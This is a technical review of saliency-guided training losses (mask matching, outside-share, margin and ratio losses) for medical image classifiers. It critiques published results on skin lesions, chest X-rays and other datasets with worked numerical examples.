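Here α serves as the penalty weight and w balances the two regions. The cap τ, normally 0.7, is needed because a lesion rarely fills its box. Once the average inside the box reaches τ, raising it further does not reduce the first term, so the network does not have to highlight the healthy tissue in the corners. Below the cap and with w = 1, the sum is the outside mean minus the inside mean, so it closely resembles the margin losses on region averages. Zhuang and colleagues first train the network normally, then add the new terms in a second stage, when its maps are good enough to correct.

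In the 2018 ISIC data, 6,705 images show ordinary moles and only 115 show dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth. Zhuang and colleagues drew boxes only for the dermatofibromas. Recall for that class (the share of its test images that the network recognised) rose from 52.2% to 73.9%, and the average recall over all seven classes rose from 74.1% to 78.2%. The test set has about 23 dermatofibromas, so the network recognised 12 of them before and 17 after.

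The extra terms apply only to images of the rare class, so they might help just by giving those images more weight. A comparison with cost-sensitive learning, which gives errors on rare classes more weight, partly addresses this possibility. Adding CARE to cost-sensitive learning still raised recall for dermatofibroma from 56.5% to 65.2%, or from 13 lesions to 15. On a set of chest X-rays with 105 images of lung opacity, recall for that class rose from 11.1% to 45.0%.

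The exact size of these gains is uncertain. Zhuang and colleagues tried w at 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, and the classifier recognised 14, 20 and 16 dermatofibromas respectively. They call the method robust to this setting, which is true of the average over all classes (about 80% each time) but hardly of dermatofibroma, the class the method is meant to help. The penalty changed the classifiers' answers as well as their saliency maps. But the experiments don't show whether the networks had been using a shortcut in the first place, because none of the tests removes or rearranges one.

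### Matching the mask pixel by pixel

In a set of mouth photographs from Indian clinics, suspicious lesions tended to appear with a tongue depressor or stained teeth. *Interpretable deep learning approach for oral cancer classification* (Figueroa, Song and colleagues, 2022) gives plausible reasons. Some patients with lesions cannot open their mouths fully, so staff used a depressor to get a clear picture, and chewing tobacco causes both cancer and stains. In one example, two of three conventionally trained networks highlighted the depressor and the third highlighted the teeth.

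Figueroa and colleagues trained a VGG19 network with guided attention inference, an existing method that adds two terms to the classification loss. The first is the squared difference between the Grad-CAM map and a mask that is 1 inside the lesion box and 0 outside, or 0 everywhere if the image has no lesion. For the second, the highlighted region is hidden and the network is run again on the rest of the image. This term penalises high class scores, so that the map has to cover the whole lesion. Figueroa and colleagues changed it to |0.5 − the sum of the class scores|. They do not specify which scores they use. If the scores are softmax probabilities, they sum to 1, so the term is constant and has no effect on training.

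Test accuracy rose from 83.8% after ordinary training to 84.8% after the guided stage, sensitivity from 74.4% to 76.6%, and specificity from 89.1% to 89.3%. Extra training may account for part of the gain, because the guided stage gave the network five more passes through the data. Figueroa and colleagues trained a conventional VGG19 for the same total number of passes, but they used it only to compare maps and did not report its accuracy. Their evidence for better localisation consists of example images. They did not test the network on photographs with the depressor removed, which would have measured how much the network still relied on the depressor.

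The scaling example shows how the mask-matching loss differs from the others. In the table, the inside and outside of the mask are one pixel each, the map is not rescaled, and the separate terms use τ = 0.7 and w = 1. Lower is better in every row.

| Loss | Start: 0.4 inside, 0.2 outside | Both halved | Inside raised to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared attribution outside | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Outside share | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
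| Separate terms | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Squared difference from mask | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.08 |

Halving both attributions raises the squared difference, because the inside attribution moves further from its target of 1. Raising the inside attribution to 1 lowers the squared difference to 0.04, but raising it further increases the difference again. With both this loss and the separate terms, raising the inside attribution stops reducing the loss at some limit, and any further reduction must come from lowering the outside attribution. The outside share has no such limit, so a network can keep lowering it by raising the inside attribution, without reducing the attribution on the ruler.

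A pixelwise target can penalise a correct classifier. Suppose the diagnosis rests on a patch of abnormal pigment that covers 10 of the 100 pixels in a box. A map that highlights only those pixels differs from the mask on the other 90, even though none of its attribution falls outside the mask. Training will push the network to spread attribution over the whole box, including any healthy skin it contains. *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning for Medical Image Diagnosis* (Uddin, Wang and Santosh, 2025) uses the Dice score, which measures overlap between the Grad-CAM map and a radiologist's region. This creates similar pressure, since the score is perfect only when the map fills the region.

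Rao and colleagues compared these designs on two large collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. Their pixelwise loss takes the absolute difference between the mask and the rescaled map. It gave the best intersection over union for a given classification score, and the share loss gave the best RMA. Neither result is surprising, because each loss did best on the measure it most resembles. For a more informative comparison, they used precise outlines, which had not been used in training, to check how much of the attribution within each box fell on the object itself. The share loss did better than the pixelwise loss for every network and layer they tried. On Waterbirds-100, the pixelwise loss raised accuracy on waterbirds on land to 51.1%, and the share loss raised it to 56.1%.

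Guidance usually lowered accuracy on the ordinary photographs, although some networks improved on both counts. Rao and colleagues attribute the drop to the test images coming from the same source as the training images, so background cues still helped classify them.

They also tested a cross-entropy loss computed only on pixels inside the mask. Attribution on a ruler outside the mask does not directly increase this loss, and in the example maps the loss had little effect.

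### Faruqui and Dubey's chest X-ray experiments

Faruqui and Dubey used VinDr-CXR, a public collection of more than 18,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists drew boxes around abnormalities. They set up seven yes-or-no tasks: enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), lung opacity, enlarged aorta, collapsed lung tissue, consolidation and thickening of the lung lining. Each task had about 1,000 to 3,000 positive images and as many negative ones. They fine-tuned a pretrained DenseNet-121 for 60 passes through the data.

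The loss starts from a Grad-CAM map rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It marks the top half of the cells with 1 and the rest with 0, and then computes

1 − (marked cells inside the boxes) / (all marked cells).

Only positive images with boxes contribute to the loss. Faruqui and Dubey chose this form because the boxes are coarse and a loss that required full overlap would encourage diffuse maps.

They varied the penalty weight (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1) and the score from which Grad-CAM takes its gradients. If z_1 and z_0 are the logits for disease and no disease and p_1 and p_0 are the probabilities, the seven scores were z_1, the difference z_1 − z_0, its absolute value, its square, and the same three versions of p_1 − p_0. Seven scores, four weights and seven diseases make 196 models, but the paper reports 224, apparently because it counts ordinary training as an eighth formulation.

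The median test accuracy stayed about the same across the four penalty weights, but the mean fell slightly and the spread grew as the weight increased, so a stronger penalty hurt some of the runs. In the one example shown in detail, pleural effusion with the squared logit difference and a weight of 0.25, the best validation accuracy was roughly 1% lower than with ordinary training. Faruqui and Dubey consider this drop small enough to accept for better explanations.

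They also rank the squared logit difference best overall. There is little reason to expect this from the formula, since rescaling cancels any factor common to every cell. Six of the seven scores depend only on the difference z_1 − z_0, so they should produce the same map and the same penalty for a positive image that the network classifies correctly. They differ when the network is wrong, because the absolute and squared versions then reverse the sign. Grad-CAM then shows the evidence against the disease, and the penalty pushes that evidence into the box. Rounding errors at extreme probabilities could also make the scores' results differ, and so could chance, since the total implies one run per combination.

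### Why top-saliency precision fell

Faruqui and Dubey report three measures of the maps. Top-saliency precision is the share of marked cells that lie inside the boxes. All-saliency precision is RMA. Annotation coverage is the share of boxes with at least 1% of their area in the marked half.

Faruqui and Dubey's loss is exactly 1 minus top-saliency precision, so a larger penalty weight should raise that precision. Instead, the average over the 49 models at each weight fell as the weight increased. Coverage also fell, while all-saliency precision rose steadily. Faruqui and Dubey suggest that a weak penalty leaves the maps broad, which makes their strongest parts more likely to overlap a box. But the marked half normally contains the same number of cells whether the map is broad or concentrated, so breadth alone should not raise top-saliency precision.

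One possible cause is the threshold. A tiny change in the network's weights shifts the map's values slightly but almost never moves a cell from one half to the other. The 0 and 1 marks therefore stay the same, the loss stays constant and its derivative is zero, so training would follow the classification loss alone. Programmers avoid this with a surrogate gradient, which replaces the step with a smooth function when the code computes derivatives. The paper mentions no surrogate and links to no code. But if the penalty had no gradient, its weight would have no effect, and the three measures should show no consistent trend as the weight rises. All-saliency precision rose at every step, which suggests that some gradient from the penalty did reach the network and that the code differs from the printed formula.

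The other possible cause is a floor on the loss. Half the map's cells are marked, so a small mask cannot hold them all. On a grid of 100 cells, a mask of 10 cells can contain at most 10 of the 50 marked ones, so precision cannot exceed 20% and the loss cannot fall below 0.8. Marking cells at random would give a precision of 10%, so precision has little room to improve for such masks. The floor can explain why precision does not rise, but it cannot explain a fall, because it is the same at every penalty weight.

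A more likely explanation is that the code trained on the values in the top half of the map instead of on ones and zeros. The paper's wording is consistent with this, since it describes retaining the top half of the saliency before it defines the binary version. Suppose that under a weak penalty all 10 mask cells have a value of 1, 40 outside cells have 0.8 and the other 50 are close to zero. Top-saliency precision is at its maximum of 20%, and all-saliency precision is 10/42, or 24%. Under a stronger penalty, suppose 6 mask cells stay at 1, 44 outside cells have 0.05 and all the others, including the remaining 4 mask cells, are close to zero. All-saliency precision rises to 6/8.2, or 73%, but top-saliency precision falls to 6/50, or 12%. Coverage also falls if the 4 lost cells made up a separate box. A loss computed from the values would fall sharply, while the loss as printed would rise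 from 0.80 to 0.88.

Ties could also lower precision, but they don't seem to explain this result, because coverage fell. Grad-CAM sets many cells to exactly zero. If more than half are zero, the printed rule marks the entire map, which lowers precision to the mask's share of the image but raises coverage to 100%.

All three measures compare the map with the radiologists' boxes, so they assess what this report calls localisation, although Faruqui and Dubey call it "spatial faithfulness". They did not alter the X-rays to test which regions drove the output, so the higher all-saliency precision could mean that the network relies more on the disease or only that it has learned to produce a better-placed map.

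A follow-up master's thesis by Faruqui (2026), *Learning With Explanations*, extends the work to transformers and to classifiers that detect several diseases at once. It reports that localisation improved by a factor of about 3 to 7 on the yes-or-no tasks and 2 to 6 on the others, without a loss of predictive performance. Gains of that size would be hard to obtain in top-half precision, where a perfect map scores at most twice as well as random marking. The thesis also tests the trained networks with several explanation methods. This is a harder test than using only the method from training, because a network can learn to produce better maps under one method without improving under the others.

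## Margin losses on region-averaged saliency

The outside-share loss keeps pushing on the network as long as any saliency lies outside the mask. A margin loss can stop earlier. It compares the mean saliency inside the mask, A_in, with the mean saliency outside it, A_out, and computes

max(0, m + A_out − A_in),

where m is the margin. With m = 0.2, means of 0.25 inside and 0.15 outside give a loss of 0.1. Once A_in reaches 0.35 the loss is zero, and raising A_in further changes nothing. CARE, the method that Zhuang and colleagues used for rare diseases, averages the same two regions, but its outside term never switches off.

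### Why a penalty might stop early

When the loss is zero, its gradient is also zero, so the network trains on the classification loss alone. In *Learning To Focus*, Hossain, Rahman and colleagues (2026) treat this as an advantage. The tissue around a lesion may help with the diagnosis, so they want saliency to be "anatomy-dominant rather than anatomy-exclusive". They also argue that rough masks are good enough, because an error along the border has little effect on two regional averages.

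If a 100-pixel lesion in a 2,500-pixel image has a saliency of 0.6 and everything else has 0.1, an accurate mask gives a gap of 0.5 between the means. A mask that also includes 100 pixels of healthy skin lowers A_in to 0.35 and the gap to 0.25. A mask that covers only half the lesion leaves A_in at 0.6 and raises A_out to 0.11, for a gap of 0.49. With m = 0.2, the loss is zero in all three cases, so neither mask error changes it. With the half-lesion mask, an outside-share loss would count the missed half as background and penalise the network for using it.

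With vision transformers, there may be another reason to tolerate some saliency on the background. *Beyond Classification* (2026) argues from a simplified model of an attention layer that networks trained only on image-level labels learn to use background patches as "registers", even when those patches contain nothing that distinguishes the classes. If so, saliency on the background does not always mean that the network is using the background's content as evidence.

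But a loss that stays small when the mask is wrong can also stay small when the saliency map is wrong. Suppose the mask is accurate and the saliency of 0.6 lies on a 100-pixel ruler instead of the lesion. A_in is then 0.1 and A_out is 0.121, so with m = 0 the loss is only 0.021. Hossain and colleagues multiply their loss by λ = 0.1, which would reduce this to 0.002. For the toy melanoma in the introduction, using the ruler lowered the classification loss by 0.12, so a penalty of 0.002 would not have outweighed the benefit of using it.

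### What the margin requires

When m = 0, the loss is zero whenever A_in is at least as large as A_out. Equivalently, the share of saliency inside the mask (RMA) must be at least the share of the image that the mask covers. A uniform map meets this condition exactly. For example, if the lungs fill 40% of a chest X-ray, a map with 60% of its saliency outside them incurs no penalty.

A positive margin is stricter, but like a pixelwise target it can penalise a correct classifier. If 10 of the 100 pixels in a mask have a saliency of 1 and every other pixel in the image has 0, A_in is 0.1. With m = 0.2, the loss is then 0.1, even though all the saliency is inside the mask. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) uses an outside-share loss to avoid pushing the classifier to spread saliency over the whole mask.

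The meaning of m also depends on the scale of the map. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compares CAM and Grad-CAM maps from a DenseNet-121, which differ only by a factor equal to the number of cells in the grid. The CAM values peaked at 31.25, so on a 10 × 10 grid the Grad-CAM values would peak at 0.31. A margin of 0.2 would be trivial for the CAM map but demanding for the Grad-CAM map. Hundal and colleagues also divide Grad-CAM by the number of channels, which in most networks would shrink raw values by a further factor of several hundred.

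On an unscaled map, a network can meet a positive margin without moving any saliency. If mean saliency is 0.3 inside the mask (A_in) and 0.2 outside it (A_out), doubling the final layer's weights raises the gap from 0.1 to 0.2. With m = 0, scaling cannot turn a failure into a pass because it doesn't change which mean is larger. A network that fails can still lower its loss by scaling the map down, since halving the map halves the loss.

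Many implementations avoid the scaling problem with min–max normalisation, which rescales each map so its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The highest pixel sets the scale for all the others. Suppose a map runs from 0 to 0.5, with means of 0.30 inside the mask and 0.05 outside. After rescaling, the means are 0.6 and 0.1. If a single pixel in the raw map rises to 2.5, the rescaled means drop to about 0.12 and 0.02 and no longer meet a margin of 0.2, even though the raw means have hardly changed. This happens whether the pixel is on a ruler or in the middle of the lesion. Normalisation also stretches nearly flat maps, such as one with values between 0.500 and 0.501, to the full range, so a negligibly higher mean inside the lesion can satisfy a large margin.

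Developers could instead measure the usual scale of the map before they choose m. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a procedure for ISNet, the chest X-ray classifier trained on LRP maps. Part of its loss keeps the total absolute relevance inside the mask between two limits, C_1 and C_2, and has no gradient between them. To set the limits, they train an ordinary network for four passes through the data. During a fifth pass they record the mean M and standard deviation S of the total absolute relevance in its maps. The limits are

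C_1 = max(M/5, M − 3S)

C_2 = min(25 × C_1, M + 3S).

With M = 10 and S = 4, the permitted range is 2 to 22. Bassi and colleagues report that the natural range is similar across datasets for a given network and type of map, but can change drastically if the network or the type of map changes. A margin that works for Grad-CAM on a DenseNet therefore may not work on a ResNet. For a margin loss, one could similarly record A_in − A_out in a briefly trained network and set m from the distribution of those values.

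### Where the gradient goes

Let the mask contain N_in pixels and the rest of the image N_out, and let s_i be the saliency of pixel i. While the loss is above zero, its derivative with respect to s_i is

−1/N_in inside the mask

+1/N_out outside the mask.

Gradient descent raises saliency inside the lesion and lowers it outside. In an image of 10,000 pixels with a lesion that covers 1%, the derivative's magnitude is 1/100 for each lesion pixel and 1/9,900 for each background pixel, which is a 99-fold difference. If A_in − A_out has to rise by 0.2, 0.198 of that comes from raising the lesion's saliency and 0.002 from lowering the background's.

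More generally, if the mask covers a fraction a of the image, the region inside it supplies 1 − a of the correction. For a lesion that covers 20% of the image, that is 80%. The region outside supplies more than the inside only when the mask covers more than half the image, as a mask of a whole organ might. So for most lesions, the loss mainly trains the network to put more saliency on the lesion and does little to reduce it elsewhere.

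This calculation treats the map values as free variables, but a real network can change them only through its weights, and one weight affects many pixels. Suppose one channel has a value of 1 over the whole lesion and another has a value of 1 over the whole background. Raising the lesion channel's weight in the Grad-CAM map by 0.1 raises A_in by 0.1, and lowering the background channel's weight by 0.1 lowers A_out by 0.1. The two weights therefore receive gradients of equal size, and the imbalance disappears. The imbalance returns if the second channel responds only to a ruler covering 100 pixels, because changing its weight by 0.1 then changes A_out by only 0.001. The margin loss can therefore suppress a cue that fills the background, such as skin tone, much more effectively than it can suppress a small object.

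### Small lesions and small artefacts

Two hypothetical maps show how much saliency a network can place outside the lesion without a penalty. In the first, the lesion covers 1% of the image. In the second, the lesion covers 20% of the image and has a mean saliency of 0.30, a marker covers 1% and has a saliency of 1.0, and the remaining 79% has a saliency of 0.05.

| | Small lesion | Small artefact |
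|---|---|---|
| Area of lesion | 1% | 20% |
| A_in | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| A_out | 0.10 | 0.062 |
| Margin loss, m = 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of saliency inside the mask | 3.9% | 54.8% |
| Outside-share loss | 0.96 | 0.45 |

The small lesion has four times the mean saliency of its surroundings, but the surroundings are 99 times larger and hold 96% of the total saliency. Raising m is not practical. Even if every lesion pixel had the maximum saliency of 1, A_out would have to fall to 0.01 before the lesion held half of the total, which corresponds to a margin of 0.99. With 96% of the saliency outside the lesion, the outside-share loss is close to its maximum, so it still trains the model to reduce that share.

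In the other map, the marker is the most salient part of the image, but averaging it with the rest of the background hides this. If the saliency values add up to the logit, the marker contributes one-sixth as much as the lesion, which would matter only for borderline cases. But with m = 0 and no rescaling, the marker's saliency could rise to 20 without a penalty, because A_out would still be just under 0.30. The marker would then contribute more than three times as much as the lesion.

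Removing the marker would lower the outside-share loss only from 0.45 to 0.40, because most of the outside saliency is spread thinly over the other 79% of the image. This loss also pushes saliency down equally at marker pixels and other background pixels. Squaring the attributions gives the marker more weight, so that it accounts for 84% of the sum of squares outside the mask. The squared penalty of Ross and colleagues is therefore better targeted than either alternative for a small artefact with a high peak.

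The original ISNet paper, *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, handles small artefacts by changing how background relevance is pooled. The loss divides the absolute relevance map by its mean inside the mask, sets the inside to zero and ranks what remains. A parameter d then moves the pooled score r from the plain average (d = 1) to the maximum (d = 0). With the usual settings, the background loss for each map simplifies to ln(1 + r). If the numbers in the artefact example were relevance scores, the marker's score would become 1.0/0.30 = 3.3. Average pooling would give r = 0.17 and a loss of 0.15, while maximum pooling would give a loss of 1.5. Lower values of d make the network more resistant to small artefacts but can make training less stable. Dividing by the inside mean also closes the scaling loophole, because shrinking the whole map leaves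 r unchanged.

Comparing regions one by one would also expose the marker. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) uses a ranking loss in which a target region must outscore each remaining candidate by a margin δ. The loss trains a network to pick out the same regions after a geometric transformation of the image, and its targets come from an attribution search instead of a lesion mask. With a mask as the target, the same formula would compare the lesion's 0.30 directly with the marker's 1.0 and give a loss of δ + 0.7.

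The two examples also show why one localisation score is not enough to evaluate a margin loss. *endoExplain* (2026), a protocol for auditing colonoscopy classifiers, separately records whether the saliency map's peak lies inside the lesion and what share of the map's total saliency falls there. A peak test would flag the marker example but could pass the small-lesion example, even though only 3.9% of the saliency is inside the lesion.

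### Locus

Locus, a method by Hossain and colleagues, uses a margin loss with m = 0. Its masks come from a segmentation model that takes text prompts such as "lungs", so nobody has to draw them. The saliency map is Grad-CAM from the last convolutional layer. The network trains on the classification loss alone for five epochs, then λ rises from 0 to 0.1 over the next five. Training lasts 100 epochs in total. They use the same λ for every dataset and network.

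The method stops gradients at Grad-CAM's channel weights, so the loss pushes on each channel's activations inside the mask in proportion to that channel's weight. In the earlier 2 × 2 example, the ruler channel had a weight of 1 and the lesion-texture channel had 0.5. A margin loss would push twice as hard to raise the ruler channel's response on the lesion as to raise the lesion-texture channel's, provided the ruler channel is at least slightly active there. The network could satisfy the loss this way and still respond to rulers elsewhere.

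Hossain and colleagues compared Locus with ordinary training, with a network that receives only the masked part of the image, and with the Dice-guided training of Uddin and colleagues. They used ResNet, EfficientNet and DenseNet on six datasets. Averaging each method's test accuracy over the three networks gives these percentages:

| Task | Ordinary | Masked input | Dice-guided | Locus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
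| Skin lesions, seven classes | 85.4 | 82.0 | 82.6 | 88.1 |
| Pneumonia in children's chest X-rays | 90.7 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 92.4 |
| Benign or malignant bone tumours | 81.6 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 89.2 |
| Cell types in tissue samples | 82.0 | 77.0 | 81.8 | 87.1 |
| Findings on chest X-rays (ChestX-ray8) | 81.4 | 84.1 | 84.3 | 87.5 |
| Scarring in heart MRI | 78.8 | 80.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |

Locus had the highest accuracy in 17 of the 18 combinations of dataset and network, with gains of 1.1 to 9.6 points over ordinary training. The exception was EfficientNet on ChestX-ray8, where Dice-guided training had higher accuracy than Locus (88.57% compared with 87.83%) and a higher F1 score (87.83% compared with 86.74%).

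The masked-input results give some support to the argument for letting classifiers use context. Removing the background lowered accuracy for all three networks on skin lesions and on tissue samples. But the masks may have cut off parts of the lesions, which would also lower accuracy. The comparison with Dice guidance is harder to interpret, because that method also uses a different classification objective, designed for learning from a few examples, and normally requires outlines from radiologists.

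Some of the baselines look weak. On bone tumours, an ordinary EfficientNet had an accuracy of 81.9% but an F1 score of only 74.0%. A gap like that usually means the network does poorly on the rarer class. Locus raised the two scores to 91.5% and 91.1%. This was its largest gain in accuracy, but it could partly reflect a failure in the baseline's training that other changes would also have fixed. The results table has one figure per setting, without repeated runs or a measure of spread. On heart MRI, ResNet's accuracies match 68 and 74 correct answers out of 89, so the gain of almost seven points may amount to six videos.

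The size of the gains is also puzzling because the loss may rarely apply. In the example maps from breast ultrasound and chest X-rays, Hossain and colleagues observe that an ordinary ResNet's saliency "largely matches" that of Locus and stays reasonably well focused on the lesion or lungs. For such images, A_in already exceeds A_out, so the loss is zero and Locus trains exactly as the ordinary network does. Yet ResNet gained 7.6 points on ChestX-ray8. The example X-rays come from another dataset, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. The paper doesn't report the share of training images with a loss above zero, which would have settled the question.

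In a separate experiment on BUSI, a public set of 780 breast ultrasound images, they varied λ for a ResNet:

| λ | Accuracy (%) | Matching count out of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.73 | 85 |
| 0.1 | 87.76 | 86 |
| 0.3 | 85.71 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 87.76 | 86 |
| 0.7 | 86.73 | 85 |
| 0.9 | 87.76 | 86 |

The paper does not state the size of this test set, but it was plausibly 98 images. All the accuracies match whole numbers out of 98, which is 15% of about 650, and Hossain and colleagues leave out the normal scans and hold out 15% of the images when a dataset has no standard split. If the test set did have 98 images, the best settings classified one more image correctly than ordinary training did, and λ = 0.3 classified one fewer. Hossain and colleagues suggest that intermediate values may constrain the network too much, but a difference of one image is too small to need that explanation.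 The experiment mainly indicates that λ made little difference on this dataset.

Hossain and colleagues support their claim that Locus improves the maps only with pictures, which show saliency covering both lungs instead of one, or following the heart muscle as it moves. They do not measure localisation or faithfulness. They tested the networks on chest X-rays with altered brightness or contrast, blur or noise. As these changes grew stronger, networks trained with Locus kept more of their accuracy than those trained ordinarily. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to Locus discouraging reliance on background features, which such changes easily disrupt. But blur and noise affect the lungs as well as the background, so Locus may instead have made the networks more stable in general. A test that changed only the background would have been more informative.

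### A margin on the ratio

Liang, Cazier and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-guided classification and tumor localization of combined hepatocellular-cholangiocarcinoma*, use a positive margin on a ratio instead of a difference. Their classifier assigns microscope slides of liver tumours to one of two main cancer types or to a combined type. A slide is too large to process whole, so the network divides it into patches and weights them with attention layers. The ranking term is

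max(0, m − μ_high/μ_low),

where μ_high and μ_low are the network's mean attention on patches that should matter and on patches that should not. A ratio does not depend on the overall scale, so m = 3 always means three times as much attention on the average important patch. Its weakness is a denominator near zero. *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) evaluates maps with the inverse ratio, outside over inside, and warns that it can diverge when a mask contains no positive relevance. Liang and colleagues set a minimum value for the denominator.

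They also define the two regions without a mask. A simpler network, trained only to tell the two main cancer types apart, supplies a reference map. The patches with the highest reference values form one group and those with the lowest form the other. Since quantiles define both groups, their relative size doesn't depend on how much of the slide the tumour covers, which avoids the imbalance that small lesions cause. But the reference network was trained on slide labels alone, so the new network may learn any shortcut the reference network uses.

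To check the maps, Liang and colleagues used outlines of the tumour on 30 slides of each main type. They divided the mean attention inside the tumour by the mean outside. With guidance, this ratio rose from 3.04 to 5.66 for cholangiocarcinoma and from 1.75 to 6.50 for hepatocellular carcinoma. Six of the 30 hepatocellular slides had a ratio below 1 without guidance, meaning that the average patch of tumour received less attention than the average patch outside it, but none did with guidance. The tumour's share of the total attention also depends on its size. At a ratio of 6.5, a tumour that covers half the slide receives 87% of the attention, but one that covers a tenth receives only 42%.

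Classification did not improve. The F1 score, averaged over the three classes, went from 0.880 to 0.872 on 183 test slides, and recall for cholangiocarcinoma fell from 91.5% to 88.4%, or about two of 62 slides. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between classification and localisation, although a drop this small could be due to chance. They claim only that the maps became more plausible, which their measurements support. The margin's contribution is unknown, because they switched on the ranking term together with three other attention losses, and the paper does not give the value of m.

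### The same averages without a margin

Hundal and colleagues use the same two averages as a margin loss but minimise A_out − A_in directly. This loss has no zone of zero gradient, so training keeps changing the map until it fills the mask and is empty elsewhere. They argue that a loss that only suppresses saliency outside the mask cannot recover evidence missing inside it. To illustrate this, they shrank masks step by step and used the shrunken masks as saliency maps. Their loss rose steadily as the maps shrank, while an outside-only loss did not change. A margin loss with m = 0.2 would stay at zero until the map covered less than a fifth of the mask. Whether it should rise sooner depends on whether the whole lesion matters for the diagnosis or only part of it.

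Unlike Hossain and colleagues, they measured faithfulness. They removed pixels from each image in order of saliency and recorded how quickly the network's confidence fell, then restored pixels in the same order to an empty image. The area under the removal curve was 13.6% lower than with ordinary training, and the area under the insertion curve was 6.4% higher. Both changes suggest that the maps identify influential pixels better. However, these figures combine breast ultrasound with photographs of pets and flowers. The test used one image per class from each of ten data splits, so each network was tested on three ultrasound images per split, compared with 37 images of pets and 102 of flowers.

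Their most revealing comparison replaces the segmentation masks with regions from CLIP, a general model trained on images and text. These regions proved to be poor guides. In a pilot study on the photographs, they were often fragmented or in the wrong place. Averaging the breast ultrasound results over six networks gives:

| Training | Overlap of map and lesion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.6% | 80.0% |
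| Guided by CLIP regions | 2.5% | 83.6% |
| Guided by segmentation masks | 38.0% | 85.5% |

Guidance from CLIP regions raised accuracy by 3.6 points, about two-thirds of the gain from real masks, even though the saliency maps overlapped with the lesions less than they did after ordinary training. One unstable baseline inflates this fraction. Ordinary training of the vision transformer reached only 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points across the splits. Without that network, the gains are 1.9 points with CLIP regions and 4.3 points with masks. Accurate masks therefore seem to improve accuracy further, but a substantial part of the gain does not depend on directing the network to the lesion. Hundal and colleagues conclude that guidance helps generalisation "regardless of how reference regions are obtained".

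The same could be true of Locus. Training it with masks from other patients would show how much of its gain comes from the anatomy, but Hossain and colleagues did not run this control.

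## Masks, healthy images and evidence outside the lesion

Every loss described so far relies on the mask to show where the evidence is. But annotators disagree about where a lesion ends, and a healthy scan has no lesion to outline. Some diagnoses also depend on tissue well outside the lesion, which even a perfect outline would exclude.

### Outlines, boxes and organ masks

Outlines that people draw or check by hand are the most expensive masks, and they are still uncertain because annotators disagree. Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, collected 5,111 outlines of 2,394 dermoscopic images from 15 annotators, with at least two outlines per image. The mean Dice score, which is twice the shared area of two outlines divided by the sum of their areas, was 0.791 for benign lesions and 0.753 for malignant ones.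 If two outlines have the same area, a score of 0.753 means that about a quarter of each lies outside the other. In 23 images the outlines did not overlap, so a penalty based on one would have treated everything inside the other as background.

The difference between the classes is small compared with the standard deviation within each class, which is about 0.22. But an irregular border is a sign of melanoma and is hard to trace, so the mask is least reliable where some of the evidence lies. According to *IMA++* (2025), which describes the same collection, expert dermatologists prefer tighter outlines. A tight outline can leave the outer edge of the lesion outside the mask, and an outside-mass penalty then discourages the network from using that edge.

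A bounding box takes less time to draw than a mask but includes healthy tissue. An upright oval lesion fills at most 79% of its box, and a thin diagonal lesion fills far less. Faruqui and Dubey note that the radiologists' boxes on their chest X-rays can also miss part of the disease. Developers may not need many boxes. Rao and colleagues tried using boxes for only 25 everyday photographs, 1% of their PASCAL VOC training images. The share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 points, and the F1 score fell by 0.3 points. Boxes for 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes for all of them.

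Manual masks are impractical for large collections of three-dimensional scans. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (Draelos and Carin, 2021) used 36,316 scans of 405 slices each and covered 80 types of abnormality. Draelos and Carin calculated that marking everything by hand would take more than a billion annotations, or 30 years of nonstop work at one second each. At 2,000 working hours a year, the job would take about 160 years.

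Draelos and Carin generated organ masks with a program that finds the lungs as large dark regions, splits them into left and right, and marks a central region containing the heart and great vessels. Another program searches the radiology report for the location of each abnormality. In 4% of scans, severe disease caused the mask to miss one or both lungs, and they substituted a crude division of the scan into left, right and centre. Lung tissue filled with fluid is no longer dark, so the first program tends to leave diseased tissue out of the mask. The 4% counts only missing lungs, so a mask that lacks a single diseased lobe could go undetected.

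### Prompting a segmentation model patch by patch

Segmentation foundation models are large pretrained networks that outline whatever a prompt describes, so each additional mask takes almost no extra work. Hossain and colleagues used one called Medical SAM3 to make most of the masks for Locus. When they prompted it with a whole chest X-ray, it frequently outlined only one lung. They cut each image into a grid of patches, ran the same text prompt on every patch and merged the results, which largely solved the problem.

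A mask that omits a diseased lung can make saliency less accurate. Suppose each lung covers 20% of the image, the pneumonia is in the left lung and the mask contains only the right. If mean saliency is 0.5 in the left lung, 0.1 in the right and 0.05 elsewhere, A_in is 0.10 and A_out is 0.16. The margin loss with m = 0 is then positive, and it trains the network to move saliency from the diseased lung to the healthy one. The argument by Hossain and colleagues that coarse or partial masks are good enough therefore holds only if the mask includes the diseased area.

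Patching also introduces errors. On retinal photographs, four patches recovered finer blood vessels than two, but a thin vessel can appear broken where it crosses between patches. On skin lesions, two patches usually did about as well as the whole image. The whole image worked better when the lesion's texture was uneven and the diagnosis depended mainly on its border, because patching broke up the outline. Merging also keeps every false detection. If the model wrongly marks something in 5% of patches without a lesion, and the lesion lies in a single patch, the chance of at least one false region is 14% with four patches and 54% with 16.

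Neither way of prompting works well when the lesion has a blurred edge or little contrast with the surrounding tissue. Hair, ruler marks and uneven pigment in dermoscopic images also cause failures. Ruler marks are a particular concern because a mask that includes the ruler rewards the network for placing saliency on it. Hossain and colleagues show example images of these failures but do not report how often they occur.

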